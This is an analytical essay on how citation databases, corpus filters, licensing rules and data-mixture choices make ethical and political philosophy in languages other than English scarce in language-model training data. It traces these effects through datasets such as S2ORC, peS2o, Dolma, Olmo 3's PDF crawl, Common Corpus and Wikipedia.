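Non-English philosophy can go uncited even when it is easy to find, so gaps in databases, which people often blame, may not fully explain its neglect. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that only one of 2,166 citations to works published since 2000 was to a work in a language other than English. In 2013, about 27% of the journals listed in PhilPapers, an online catalogue of philosophy, were not in English. If authors had cited recent work in proportion to those journals, nearly 600 of the citations would have been to non-English work. That estimate is crude, because journals differ in size and many citations are to books, but even a tenth of it would be nearly 60 citations.

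The European journals in their study are a good test because all of them were in both JSTOR and PhilPapers, so an American philosopher with university library access could have found them within minutes. Authors in these journals also thought recent work in their own languages was worth citing, since it received 62% of their citations to works from this century. Low quality could explain why English-language authors cited less of this work, but it is hard to believe that it explains why they cited it only once.

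Language is an obvious barrier, but translating work may not be enough to get it noticed. Contesi quotes the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock's complaint that "even work that has been translated tends to be ignored". In *What to do about gender and geo/linguistic bias in academic citations?*, Robeyns (2019) describes reviewing philosophy journal submissions that cited none of the important work on their topic by philosophers outside the main academic centres, and suspects that people tend to cite those they have met. These are two philosophers' impressions, but they are consistent with the counts.

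For recent philosophy in French, German or Spanish, the evidence points mainly to neglect by readers, but much other work is missing from the databases. Web of Science lacked nearly all the local-language articles in the seven-country study, and PhilPapers listed only one of the fifteen elite Chinese journals. Even if it listed all fifteen, articles in English-language journals might still rarely cite them, since most people who write for those journals presumably can't read Chinese.

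Each cause can also make the other worse. Databases select journals partly by their citations, so neglect by English-speaking scholars can help keep a journal out of an index, and fewer scholars will then come across it. Separating the two effects would require comparing citations to similar journals before and after a database added some of them, which none of these studies did.

If a database lists a Spanish article on political obligation but no one cites it, a crawler may find the article, but an English-only filter will remove it. A language model could still learn the argument from English articles that discuss it, if any existed, but better indexing would not create them.

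### Does English already carry these traditions?

One could reply that English is now the shared language of philosophy, and that scholars everywhere use it to write about non-Western traditions. The 97% figure alone can't refute this, because it measures the language of the cited works, not their subject. For example, an essay on Confucius written in English by a philosopher in Hong Kong counts as an English work.

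The same data allow a test of this reply, though. An article on Confucian or Islamic ethics would almost certainly cite some classical texts, and the coder counted these under their original language even in translation. The 3,556 citations included no works originally in Chinese, Arabic or Sanskrit, only works in English, ancient Greek, Latin, German, French and Italian. In these issues, at least, the most prestigious journals published practically no close study of those traditions. Specialist English-language journals such as *Philosophy East and West* do publish it, but the sample did not include them. The reply may therefore be right about English-language scholarship as a whole, and a model could learn a lot from those journals.

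A shared language should also let people from many countries contribute. Contesi points out that the use of English could explain why so few cited works are in other languages, but not why non-native speakers wrote so few of the influential works in English. They wrote only about 5% of the 500 papers and books that four leading journals cited most between 1993 and 2013. In a sample of eighteen journals from 2013 to 2017, about 69% of authors were native speakers. The figure for the four logic journals was 42%, so the share in the general and ethics journals must have been above 69%. Part of this difference may arise because logic relies more on symbols and less on polished prose, but two of the four logic journals were based in the Netherlands, and those two had the fewest native speakers.

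Peters and colleagues surveyed 1,615 philosophers, about four-fifths of them non-native English speakers, on the effects of working in English. Non-native speakers reported needing up to twice as long to read an English article. They also had 35% fewer English publications than native speakers, after adjustment for academic position, country group and how much their native language mattered to their careers. Of the non-native speakers, 88% said using English so much had reduced their ability to discuss philosophy in their native language. The data are self-reported, and people who had struggled with English may have been more likely to volunteer.

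## How does a database record become training text?

Before a language model can learn from an article listed in a database, somebody has to obtain the article's text, extract it and add it to a corpus. Some articles drop out at each step. The best-documented example is S2ORC, the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, which the Allen Institute for AI built from its own database and later drew on to train its Olmo models. The paper *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives counts for nearly every step.

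### From 200 million clusters to 81 million papers

Semantic Scholar often holds several copies of one article, such as a preprint and the published version. Its software groups copies with similar titles or matching DOIs into a cluster. Lo and colleagues began with about 200 million clusters and 31.3 million PDFs.

They extracted the text from the PDFs with GROBID, a program that separates a paper's paragraphs from its captions, tables and references. GROBID works poorly on documents that aren't ordinary papers, so they discarded PDFs wider than they were tall (probably slides) and those with more than 50 pages (probably dissertations or reports). Their appendix lists 2.27 million PDFs over the page limit, although their totals for the whole stage imply a smaller loss. The limit would also exclude most scholarly books, including those in English that are free to read.

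They then put the clusters through four filters, in this order:

- 20,000 clusters had no title.
- 0.3 million had no authors.
- 80.0 million had fewer than 100 characters of text, counting abstract and body together.
- 15.2 million were not mainly in English.

This left 81.1 million papers. The kept and discarded clusters total only 176.6 million, and the paper does not explain what happened to the other 23 million or so.

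Language looks like a minor cause of loss in these counts partly because each filter examined only what the earlier ones had let through. A Turkish article with a title and an author but no abstract or PDF counts among the 80.0 million, and nobody checked its language. S2ORC therefore lost at least 15.2 million non-English works. Of the 96.3 million clusters that reached the language filter, 16% failed it. If the same share of the 80.0 million was non-English, S2ORC lost another 13 million non-English works, though the real share could easily be higher or lower.

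Removing the 80.0 million records had very little effect on what a language model could learn, because they contained almost no useful text. The main loss came earlier, when Semantic Scholar failed to obtain an abstract or a PDF for them. The language filter, however, removed works that did have text. Lo and colleagues explain that they filtered by language because GROBID makes fewer mistakes on English papers. They kept a paper only if a language-detection program gave English a score of at least 0.9, so even an English article with long quotations in Arabic or Sanskrit might have been removed.

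### Which papers counted as open access

S2ORC has only a catalogue entry and an abstract for most of its 81.1 million papers. Semantic Scholar had PDFs for 28.9 million of them, but Lo and colleagues released text from only the 8.1 million PDFs they could identify as open access. From the other PDFs, they released only the reference lists.

A paper counted as open access if it came from arXiv, the open-access part of PubMed Central (a biomedical archive) or the ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics). It also counted if it was listed as open in Unpaywall, a database of free, legal copies of scholarly works that identifies each work by its DOI.

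This is a reasonable way to avoid redistributing papers without permission, but it means S2ORC leaves out the full text of free journals that have no DOIs and aren't in any of the three archives. Many African journals were probably in this position, since over half the articles in African Journals Online have no DOI. The S2ORC paper doesn't say how many of the 20.8 million PDFs that failed the test were free to read.

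The test also suits some fields better than others. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, and medical researchers have PubMed Central, but the list includes no philosophy archive. Most philosophy papers could therefore qualify only through Unpaywall. The table uses the paper's counts, which assign each work to one field according to Microsoft's labels.

| Field | Papers in S2ORC | With full text | Share with full text |
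|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 4.9 million | 838,000 | 17% |
| Biology | 9.6 million | 1.6 million | 17% |
| Medicine | 12.8 million | 1.8 million | 14% |
| Economics | 2.3 million | 198,000 | 9% |
| Sociology | 1.6 million | 93,000 | 6% |
| Political science | 1.8 million | 69,000 | 4% |
| Philosophy | 384,000 | 15,000 | 4% |
| History | 690,000 | 22,000 | 3% |
| All fields | 81.1 million | 8.1 million | 10% |

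Philosophy makes up about 0.5% of the papers but only 0.2% of the full texts, while medicine and biology together make up 42% of the full texts. Paywalls must explain some of this difference, but the counts can't show how much because they combine paywalled papers with free papers that the test failed to recognise.

### Two invented articles

Suppose a bioethicist in Nairobi writes an English paper about consent in malaria trials that appears in the open-access part of PubMed Central. A philosopher in Brazil writes a Portuguese paper about republican liberty for a free journal that her department runs and that doesn't assign DOIs. Both are 20 pages long and have a title, an author and an abstract, and Semantic Scholar's crawler has found both PDFs.

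S2ORC includes the full text of the bioethics paper because the paper is open access through PubMed Central, has enough text, and is in English.

The Brazilian paper has no DOI and isn't in any of the three archives, so it doesn't count as open access. The language filter then removes what is left of it. Solving only one of these problems would not be enough, as the table shows.

| Version of the Brazilian paper | Open-access test | Language filter | What S2ORC keeps |
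|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, no DOI | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Portuguese, with a DOI that Unpaywall lists as open | Passes | Fails | Nothing |
| English, no DOI | Fails | Passes | Title, abstract and references |
| English, with a DOI that Unpaywall lists as open | Passes | Passes | Full text |

Campaigns to give small journals DOIs would therefore have improved S2ORC's coverage of English-language journals in Lagos or Manila, but not of Portuguese-language ones. The program might still have kept a Portuguese paper if it identified the language from an English abstract, but Lo and colleagues do not specify which text it examined.

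The example also suggests that S2ORC covers some kinds of ethics better than others. Medical ethics can get in through a large medical archive, but political philosophy has nothing comparable. Microsoft may well have labelled the Nairobi paper as medicine. If so, the corpus contains more ethics than the count of 15,000 philosophy papers suggests, though the extra material would be mostly about patients, trials and doctors.

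### From S2ORC to Olmo 2

S2ORC changed after this first version. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, used the July 2020 release, which described 136 million articles. That release evidently included non-English articles, because they had to remove them. They also call the part they used "STEM-heavy" (dominated by science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Since January 2023, the Allen Institute for AI has distributed S2ORC as a regular product through Semantic Scholar's public interface.

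The institute also made peS2o, a version for training language models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dolma* as about 40 million open-access papers, already cleaned and without duplicates. They added it unchanged to Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models. It supplied 38.8 million documents and 70 billion of Dolma's 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.3%. *OLMo* (2024) gives 57 billion tokens for the same documents because it used a different program to divide text into tokens.

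Many of these documents are probably not whole papers. They average about 1,300 words, or 1,800 tokens, which is very short for a journal article. English documents in *SciLaD* (Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025), a similar corpus built from full texts, average about 6,000 tokens. The most likely explanation is that much of peS2o consists of abstracts. A model may learn from an abstract that somebody has criticised Rawls's theory of justice, but abstracts seldom give the criticism in any detail.

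Dolma is English-only by design. Soldaini and colleagues wanted it to resemble other developers' corpora, as far as those were known, and they acknowledge that this reinforces the treatment of English as the default language. Even if a more accurate peS2o had included papers in Portuguese, Dolma would have excluded them.

Olmo 2's training used peS2o in two stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens included 58.6 billion from peS2o, or 1.5%. Another 20.8 billion came directly from arXiv, which increased the share of physics, mathematics and computer science.

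peS2o's share was much larger in mid-training. The 7-billion-parameter model used a selection of 50 billion tokens, 5.85% of them from peS2o. The two larger models used selections of 100 billion and 300 billion tokens, with 9.5% and 19.4% from peS2o, respectively. The largest selection contained all of peS2o, so a bioethics paper in peS2o would have appeared at least twice, the second time in a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

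If philosophy's share of peS2o was between its share of S2ORC's full texts (0.2%) and its share of all S2ORC papers (0.5%), Olmo 2's pretraining corpus contained between 100 million and 300 million tokens of academic philosophy from this source, less than 0.01% of the total. This rough estimate assumes that the later release had the same balance of fields as the first, and it leaves out any philosophy on ordinary web pages.

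A model apparently needs only a modest share of scholarly text to learn how scholars write. Soldaini and colleagues trained small models on text that was either 4.9% or 24.2% academic papers, and the models predicted new academic papers about equally well. But the test averaged over many fields, so it can't show whether the smaller share was enough to learn the arguments of a particular school of philosophy. Olmo 3 no longer depends on S2ORC's open-access test, because its developers replaced peS2o with their own crawl.

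### Philosophy papers in the Pile

The Pile, an older open corpus, included a small set of open-access papers from PhilPapers, the philosophy catalogue. According to Soldaini and colleagues, the Pile held 387 billion tokens, about an eighth as many as Dolma, and developers used it to train GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia. These models are now mainly of historical interest.

PhilPapers lists many articles that it cannot supply as free text, so we can't tell the languages of the papers in the Pile from the share of PhilPapers journals that are not in English, which was about 27% in 2013. A journal in Polish could add to that share without contributing any papers to the Pile.

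Developers who used the Pile did not always include its philosophy texts. According to Soldaini and colleagues, Meta used only eight parts of the Pile to train OPT, an early open model, and left out PhilPapers. The developers said they omitted parts that had made training unstable in a test with a small model.

### Why is openly licensed science still so English?

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent training dataset, intended to include many languages. It contains about two trillion tokens of text that is either out of copyright or under an open licence. One of its six parts, Open Science, has 19.2 million documents and 281 billion tokens. Most of Open Science comes from OpenAlex, which covers far more non-English work than Web of Science or Scopus. Even so, nearly 85% of the documents in Open Science are in English.

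Langlais and colleagues selected works from OpenAlex by licence. They accepted works in the public domain and works under two Creative Commons licences, CC BY and CC BY-SA. Both licences allow anyone to reuse a work if they credit its author, and CC BY-SA also requires them to share adaptations on the same terms. Selecting by licence excludes a journal that is free to read but forbids commercial use. It also excludes any journal whose licence is missing from its OpenAlex record, even if that licence would qualify.

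They attribute the 85% to the nature of open scientific publishing, but their figure combines at least three causes. Scholars publish a great deal in English, OpenAlex misses a lot of work in other languages, and the licence rule may remove more of the non-English work that OpenAlex does include. SciLaD provides a useful comparison. Foppiano and colleagues downloaded 31.6 million PDFs using Unpaywall's records from June 2023, and measured their languages before selecting by language or licence.

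| Collection | Share in English | What a work needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex articles, 2000–2020 (Céspedes and colleagues, corrected labels) | 68% | A record in OpenAlex |
| PDFs from Unpaywall, 2023 (Foppiano and colleagues) | 77% | A DOI and a free PDF that downloaded |
| Open Science in Common Corpus (Langlais and colleagues) | Nearly 85% | For most of the collection, a record in OpenAlex and one of the accepted licences |

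Taken at face value, requiring a DOI and a free PDF adds about nine percentage points to the English share, and the licence rule adds about eight more. The real effects could be quite different, because the three collections cover different years and document types, and the researchers identified languages in different ways. A proper comparison would start with one set of OpenAlex records, apply the requirements one at a time, and identify the languages with the same program after each step.

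The effect of licences is probably larger than eight points. Langlais and colleagues also added European material that OpenAlex does not index well, and Open Science includes separate French, Spanish and German sets. Without these additions, the English share of Open Science would presumably have been above 85%.

The same sets make up about 25% of Open Science's tokens. If they contain only the languages in their names, English accounts for at most about 75% of the collection's tokens, compared with nearly 85% of its documents. Non-English documents may be longer, since the collection includes theses as well as articles. A model is trained on tokens, so the lower figure is the better guide to the mix of languages in its training text.

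Licence rules can affect languages unequally even if scholars everywhere are equally willing to share their work. Foppiano and colleagues could not identify a licence for 54% of their articles, because publishers put the information in many places, such as the article, its web page or a separate policy. A large publisher can send a standard licence code with every record, but a philosophy department that runs a journal in its spare time may write "free to use with attribution" at the bottom of its website, where programs don't check. This explanation is a guess, because neither paper reports how often licences are missing in each language.

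OpenAlex's own contribution is harder to estimate. It lacked most of China's core philosophy and religion journals, so the English share of everything scholars publish is probably lower than 68%. There is no complete list of the world's scholarship to compare OpenAlex with, so nobody knows how much lower, or how much of the 85% would remain if databases were complete and every free article had a clear licence. However, the diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities show that open publishing is not always mainly English.

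Text that has been collected may still be left out of training because of its language. Nearly a quarter of the PDFs that Foppiano and colleagues downloaded were in languages other than English, mostly Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. They published the extracted text of the whole collection but used only the English documents to train their own model. If the Brazilian paper on republican liberty had a DOI and a free PDF, it could reach this stage and still be excluded because it isn't in English.

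### What the makers of closed models disclose

Nobody can trace an article through a closed model in this way. Soldaini and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in 2024 and found that OpenAI had disclosed neither the size of GPT-4's pretraining corpus nor a list of its sources, though it had said that most of the text was in English. Google said that PaLM 2's data included web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations, but not how much of each. They wrote that "we know next to nothing" about Anthropic's Claude.

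Meta listed the training sources for its first LLaMA model, released in 2023. The only source devoted to scholarly papers was arXiv, at 2.5% of the training mixture, so whatever the model learned about political philosophy came mostly from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Meta did not list the sources for Llama 2, released later that year.

Open weights let anyone download and run a model, but they do not solve this problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for models whose developers had published the pretraining, mid-training and post-training data, and found only Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

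They also tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best methods averaged 0.68. Given one text that Olmo 2 had trained on and one that it hadn't, such a method would pick the right one about two times in three. Most of the methods also need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which a company can withhold.

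## What enters by other routes: web crawls, Wikipedia and books?

Developers who gather text without using a bibliographic database avoid some of its gaps. S2ORC would have included only the titles, abstracts and references from an English-language journal with no DOIs, but a crawler that finds the journal's website can collect the full articles. Crawling helps much less with work in other languages, because developers who want an English corpus remove that work whatever its source. Books could fill the largest gap in the databases, but developers disclose so little about the books they use that outsiders can rarely check whether they do.

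### Olmo 3's own crawl of academic PDFs

A crawl of academic PDFs replaced peS2o in the training data for Olmo 3, released in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues report how many PDFs remained after each stage of cleaning.

| Stage | PDFs left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 238 million | |
| Text extraction | 160 million | Documents not in English, spam, and files that the software could not read properly |
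| Duplicate removal | 156 million | Near-copies of other documents |
| Privacy check | 148 million | Documents with personal information that nobody meant to publish |
| Final checks | 108 million | Non-English documents missed earlier, and documents with too many tables or numbers |

Text extraction and the final checks removed 118 million of the 130 million PDFs lost. Both stages test for English but also remove documents for other reasons, and the paper does not report how many the language filter removed. That number could be as high as 118 million (half of the crawl) or far lower. Nearly a quarter of the PDFs that Foppiano and colleagues downloaded for SciLaD were not in English. If Olmo 3's crawl was similar, the filter discarded about 55 million non-English PDFs.

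For scholarship in English, the crawl is a clear improvement on peS2o. The documents in its pool average about 9,600 tokens, compared with 1,800 in peS2o, so it evidently contains many more full texts. About 4.5 million documents are longer than 32,000 tokens, long enough for a thesis or a short book. S2ORC discarded PDFs of more than 50 pages, so it would probably have excluded many of these.

The imaginary philosopher in Brazil would also benefit, but only if she wrote in English. Olmo 3's crawler could then collect her whole paper, even though her department's free journal assigns no DOIs.

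The crawler still had to find her journal. It started from academic sites and paper repositories, and crawlers generally find new pages by following links, so they can easily miss a journal that few sites link to. Being in a well-known index probably helps a journal attract links, which means databases may still influence the crawl even though its developers no longer take their papers from one. Searching the released PDFs for English articles listed in African Journals Online would be a good test of this.

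Site owners' restrictions may work in the opposite direction. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restrict crawling for 45% of C4, an older web corpus, that 5% of it is fully off limits, and that the best sources are affected most. Large publishers have the lawyers and technical staff to keep crawlers out, while a small free journal may never have considered doing so. A crawler that follows such restrictions, as Olmo 3's did, could miss articles from a prestigious ethics journal but collect those from an obscure one.

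### Scholarship on ordinary web pages

Web pages make up 76.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but they may contain less scholarship than that share suggests. Langlais and colleagues point out that general crawls mostly collect HTML pages. For a scientific paper, they often collect the page with the abstract but not the PDF with the argument. A model learns little more from such a page than from a catalogue entry, so web crawls can repeat the database's thin description of a work.

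They also looked for Common Corpus's sources among the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, a popular web corpus, and found an overlap of less than 2% of pages. They call this the "open data paradox", since major sources of openly licensed text are hard to find online and even rarer in training corpora. The comparison is less informative about small journals, which would not be among the 1,000 largest domains even if FineWeb contained every article they published.

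Ettinger and colleagues give a separate count for the language filter on web pages, which removed 6.2 billion documents, or 2.4% of the original collection. Five other filters had already removed about 200 billion documents, and the language filter removed about 12% of those that remained. Far more than 12% of the web is in languages other than English, so the earlier filters must have removed many non-English pages for other reasons, such as their length or the characters they contained. The order of the filters affects the count for each one but not which documents survive, so 2.4% is only a minimum for the non-English text that Olmo 3 lost.

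The developers then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a program they had trained to give higher scores to pages that resemble chatbot conversations, example answers to instructions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They used the scores to help decide which pages to repeat and which to leave out. A friendly introduction to Confucius would presumably score well, but a close commentary on a passage of the *Analects* might not, even though it would teach a model more about how Confucian scholars argue.

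Some developers keep text in languages other than English. C4 and FineWeb 2 include multilingual text, and commercial chatbots that converse in dozens of languages have evidently learned from such text. For these chatbots, a web crawl could considerably narrow the database gap in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese, languages in which scholars put a lot of work online.

It would do less for languages with little text on the web. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has over 69 million speakers but a minimal presence in the main sources of training text, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. They also classify 27% of the world's 7,613 languages as strong in daily life but nearly absent online. That figure is doubtful because they say they divided languages at the median on each scale, yet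 their categories put 60% above the median for strength in daily life, when at most half can be. The Javanese example doesn't depend on this classification.

### Can ethics influence the data mixture?

A tradition's share of the training data can also shrink after its texts have passed every filter, when developers decide how much of each topic to use. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages and PDFs into the 24 topics defined in *Organize the Web* (2025), none of which is ethics. Philosophy falls under "Literature", with literary criticism and linguistics. "Politics" includes campaigns, legislation, geopolitics and activism, and "Religion" is a separate topic. An essay on Ubuntu would probably count as Literature, while one on Islamic political thought could go under Religion or Politics. Developers using these topics can't add more moral philosophy without also adding more linguistics.

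Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, give the formula with which the developers predicted a mixture's performance from their tiny trial models. A model's score on a task measures how badly it predicts the correct answers, in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. For each task *i*, they fitted this formula to the trial results:

score on task *i* = c_i + exp(A_i1 × p_1 + A_i2 × p_2 + … + A_im × p_m)

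Here p_1 to p_m are the shares of the *m* topics, which add up to 1. No mixture can get below the constant c_i, and A_ij describes how topic *j* affects task *i*. The lower A_ij is compared with the values for other topics, the more the task benefits from a larger share of topic *j*. The developers also limited how often any text could repeat when they searched for the best predicted average.

Few of Olmo 3's tasks could raise the share given to ethics. Ettinger and colleagues gave priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code. Of the 54 tasks they list, counting subtasks, 26 appear to be mathematics or programming, and 17 of those are one set of problems translated into different programming languages. Most of the others test general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, science or medicine. The separate task closest to ethics is SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social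 situations.

Philosophy does appear in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including moral disputes and world religions. The 57 subjects can't each have counted as a task, because there were only 54 tasks. Elsewhere, Ettinger and colleagues divide MMLU into four groups, one of them the humanities. If they did the same here, the 13 humanities subjects together made up about 2% of the weight in the average, and philosophy made up a small fraction of that. Non-Western thought would have mattered mainly through the questions on world religions and the occasional trivia question.

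Suppose a mixture with more philosophy improves the humanities score by 0.09 bits per byte but worsens the score on each of the 19 programming tasks by 0.005. The programming losses add up to 0.095, so the method would reject the mixture if nothing else changed, even if the gain in philosophy was large and the loss in programming was too small to notice.

The tiny models may also fail to show the benefit of training on philosophy. They had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, which is probably too little for following a moral argument of any length. Chen and colleagues did find that mixtures rank in much the same order when tested on models with at least 15 million parameters as on models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89. But the correlation used scores averaged over all tasks, so it could stay high even if the small models missed a benefit specific to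 philosophy.

The shares must add up to 1, so giving more weight to web pages on science, mathematics and software meant giving less to other topics. In a test with larger models, the resulting mixture worsened scores on only 13 of the 54 tasks, and never by much. When the developers optimised for question answering, mathematics or code alone, each mixture did best on its own target. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks determines the mixture, so tasks about moral and political thought would probably have led to a different one.

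The table shows the result for whole sources. The fourth column, calculated from the token counts, gives the average number of copies of each source in the final mixture.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average copies | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 | 6.9% |
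| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 | 0.04% |

A physics paper on arXiv could therefore appear more than twice, and possibly once more among the PDFs, while a typical philosophy PDF appeared about once or not at all. S2ORC's open-access test favoured the same sciences. The Olmo 3 team chose tasks that reward scientific text, which led to a similar preference.

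The developers also avoided repeating anything more than about seven times, so Wikipedia and Wikibooks could have supplied at most 0.4% of the mixture. Ettinger and colleagues say they considered a source for pretraining only if it had enough tokens to affect the model, and that small but valuable sources are better kept for mid-training. The complete published work of a minor philosophical school would be far too small to qualify as a pretraining source of its own.

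### Wikipedia in English and in other languages

Wikipedia can expose a model to scholarship that the databases miss, but much of it is cited only in non-English editions, which an English-only corpus excludes. Taylor (2026) found that 36 language editions together cite more than 5.4 million research articles, and that the English edition does not cite 2.3 million of them (about 43%). Larger non-English editions tend to have a higher proportion of citations that appear in no other edition.

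Olmo 3's developers used only the English Wikipedia and the Simple English one, which is written in basic vocabulary. Taylor warns that relying on English alone could build an English-speaking perspective into language models. The citation counts make this plausible, but they only measure what editors cite, so they can't confirm what models learn.

Some of the 2.3 million articles may themselves be in English. A German editor writing about a local beetle may cite an English-language zoology article that the English edition doesn't cite. The total also covers all fields, so it doesn't show how much work on ethics or politics the English edition lacks. Wikipedia also gives a model only an editor's summary of a cited article, often a sentence or two, and whether that conveys the argument depends on the editor.

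Wikipedia differs most from the databases in its use of books. An earlier study, *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, counted 2 million books but only a little over 1 million journal papers among the over 4 million cited publications it examined. Wikipedia's editors can cite any book they have, so when scholars in a tradition write mainly books, a Wikipedia article may be a better guide to their literature than a citation database.

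Editors have preferences of their own, however. Information Matters' *Gender and Country Biases in Wikipedia Citations to Scholarly Publications* (2023) reports gender and country imbalances among the authors Wikipedia cites. It suggests that editors may favour scholars with established reputations, which women and authors from outside the main English-speaking countries are less likely to have. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, Wikipedia partly repeats the databases' bias towards work that is already well cited.

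Wikipedia's influence on Olmo 3 was also greater than its 0.04% share of the pretraining mixture. For mid-training, the developers had another language model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. These supplied 3 billion tokens, or 3% of that stage. A general web crawl may also pick up Wikipedia pages and the many sites that copy them. This additional material could reinforce the English edition's account of the traditions it covers, but it doesn't add any that the edition leaves out.

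### Pirated, purchased and licensed books

Shadow libraries are websites that distribute books and papers without the copyright holders' permission. They could narrow the database gap more than any other source, because a reader can upload a monograph whether or not Scopus has accepted its publisher. They are also the hardest source to examine. *Canons in the Shadows* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025) describes a project to catalogue the books in two of them, Library Genesis and Z-Library, by combining tens of millions of their records with others from OpenLibrary and Goodreads.

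The records are poor, so Mazières and Poibeau plan to check them against one another and to separate works from editions and authors. The catalogue is still unfinished, and no one can rely on a count of books in Arabic or on ethics until these checks are done. Even a complete catalogue would list what the libraries hold, not which files a developer downloaded or kept after filtering.

According to Langlais and colleagues, developers trained numerous models on Books3, a set of books, until legal challenges and a copyright complaint led to its removal. The removal protected authors' rights but made it harder for researchers to check which philosophers' works those models were trained on.

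Companies can also buy and scan printed books, as Anthropic did on a large scale, according to a 2025 US court ruling. The languages and subjects of these books are not public. A company that buys in bulk from American booksellers will presumably get mostly English books that sold reasonably well in the United States. Such a collection would add many monographs that citation databases lack, but probably few from small presses in Dakar or Quito.

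Several large academic publishers, including Taylor & Francis and Wiley, have sold AI developers access to their content. These agreements can add paywalled articles and books to training data that a crawler respecting access restrictions would never reach. But large publishers' journals are the ones most likely to be in Scopus and Web of Science already, so licensing probably adds more text from the kinds of journals those databases favour. It is less likely to add a free journal of African philosophy, which has no paid access to sell and may have nobody to negotiate an agreement.

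Obtaining scholarly books may not be enough to teach a model what is in them. In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled a 900-billion-token corpus of academic books and papers from public repositories and existing collections, including S2ORC's full texts. They first trained models on 5.37 trillion tokens that excluded scientific material, then continued training with scholarly text added. Text that they had only extracted and filtered gave negligible improvement. Scores rose after other language models cleaned the text, spelled out missing reasoning steps and explained technical terms, though the total gain from this processing was a modest 1.36 points.

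Their corpus covers the natural sciences, engineering and medicine, so the result may not apply to political theory, which contains fewer compressed derivations. Still, it suggests that the number of books in a corpus may be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. A developer who applied the same method to Yoruba ethics would also be relying on a model to supply the missing explanations, and that model may have learned little about the subject.

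### Books out of copyright

Public-domain collections are much easier to inspect. Common Corpus includes one called Open Culture, a collection of books and periodicals whose copyright has expired. Langlais and colleagues list 13 main languages in it, from widely spoken ones such as English, Spanish and French to smaller ones such as Serbian and Luxembourgish. Arabic, Bengali, Latin, Persian, Russian, Sanskrit and Urdu appear only in small amounts. About 2 million of the books come from the Internet Archive, a digital library.

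All 13 main languages are European in origin, partly because Langlais and colleagues collected cultural material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, where they could check the copyright rules. Portuguese and Spanish texts might include Latin American authors, but an Indian or Egyptian library's own digital collection could not qualify. Open Culture therefore narrows the language gap for Europe but leaves most of it elsewhere.

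Harvard Library has produced a similar resource. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a 242-billion-token dataset made from the library's collections with help from Google Books, and acknowledges funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. By comparison, the full texts and abstracts in Dolma's version of peS2o total 70 billion tokens. Research libraries buy books in many languages and fields, including plenty that no citation database lists, so the dataset is a substantial addition for traditions whose arguments appear in books. It still reflects what Harvard's librarians chose to acquire and what Google scanned.

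Age is a more serious limitation of both collections. A book must be old, or otherwise exempt from copyright, to be in the public domain, and many of Open Culture's texts date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Open Culture's scanned pages also contain many recognition errors, which Langlais and colleagues wrote software to correct. These problems do little harm to coverage of Kant or Mill, whose main works are old and exist in good editions. Traditions with classical texts in Sanskrit, Arabic or Persian could also benefit if developers collected more of those texts.

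A nineteenth-century book in a European library is more likely to contain a missionary's or colonial official's account of African or indigenous American morals than an account by a thinker from one of those peoples. A model trained on a lot of this material might represent these traditions less accurately than a model trained on no text about them. Much of the scholarship that could correct such accounts is still in copyright. For example, the debate over *sumak kawsay* in Ecuador's constitution began only in this century, so public-domain libraries will have almost nothing on it for decades.

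## Do models know thinly documented traditions less well?

Language models are worse at recalling facts that appear in few of their training documents, and removing those documents lowered recall in a retraining experiment. The same is probably true of ethical and political traditions, though there is little direct evidence. The most relevant studies mostly measure what models leave out, but a model can leave out a thinker whose work it could explain well if asked.

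### How often does a fact have to appear?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) matched trivia questions with training documents. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data held around ten matching documents, and more than 55% when it held around 10,000. These counts are rough, since only about 60% of the matched documents in a sample the researchers read were relevant to the question.

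Question difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the models' trouble with rare facts, because people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining a model. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the older web corpus, C4, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained another. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that originally had only a few. This suggests that a few extra documents about an obscure school of thought would have taught models of that size very little.

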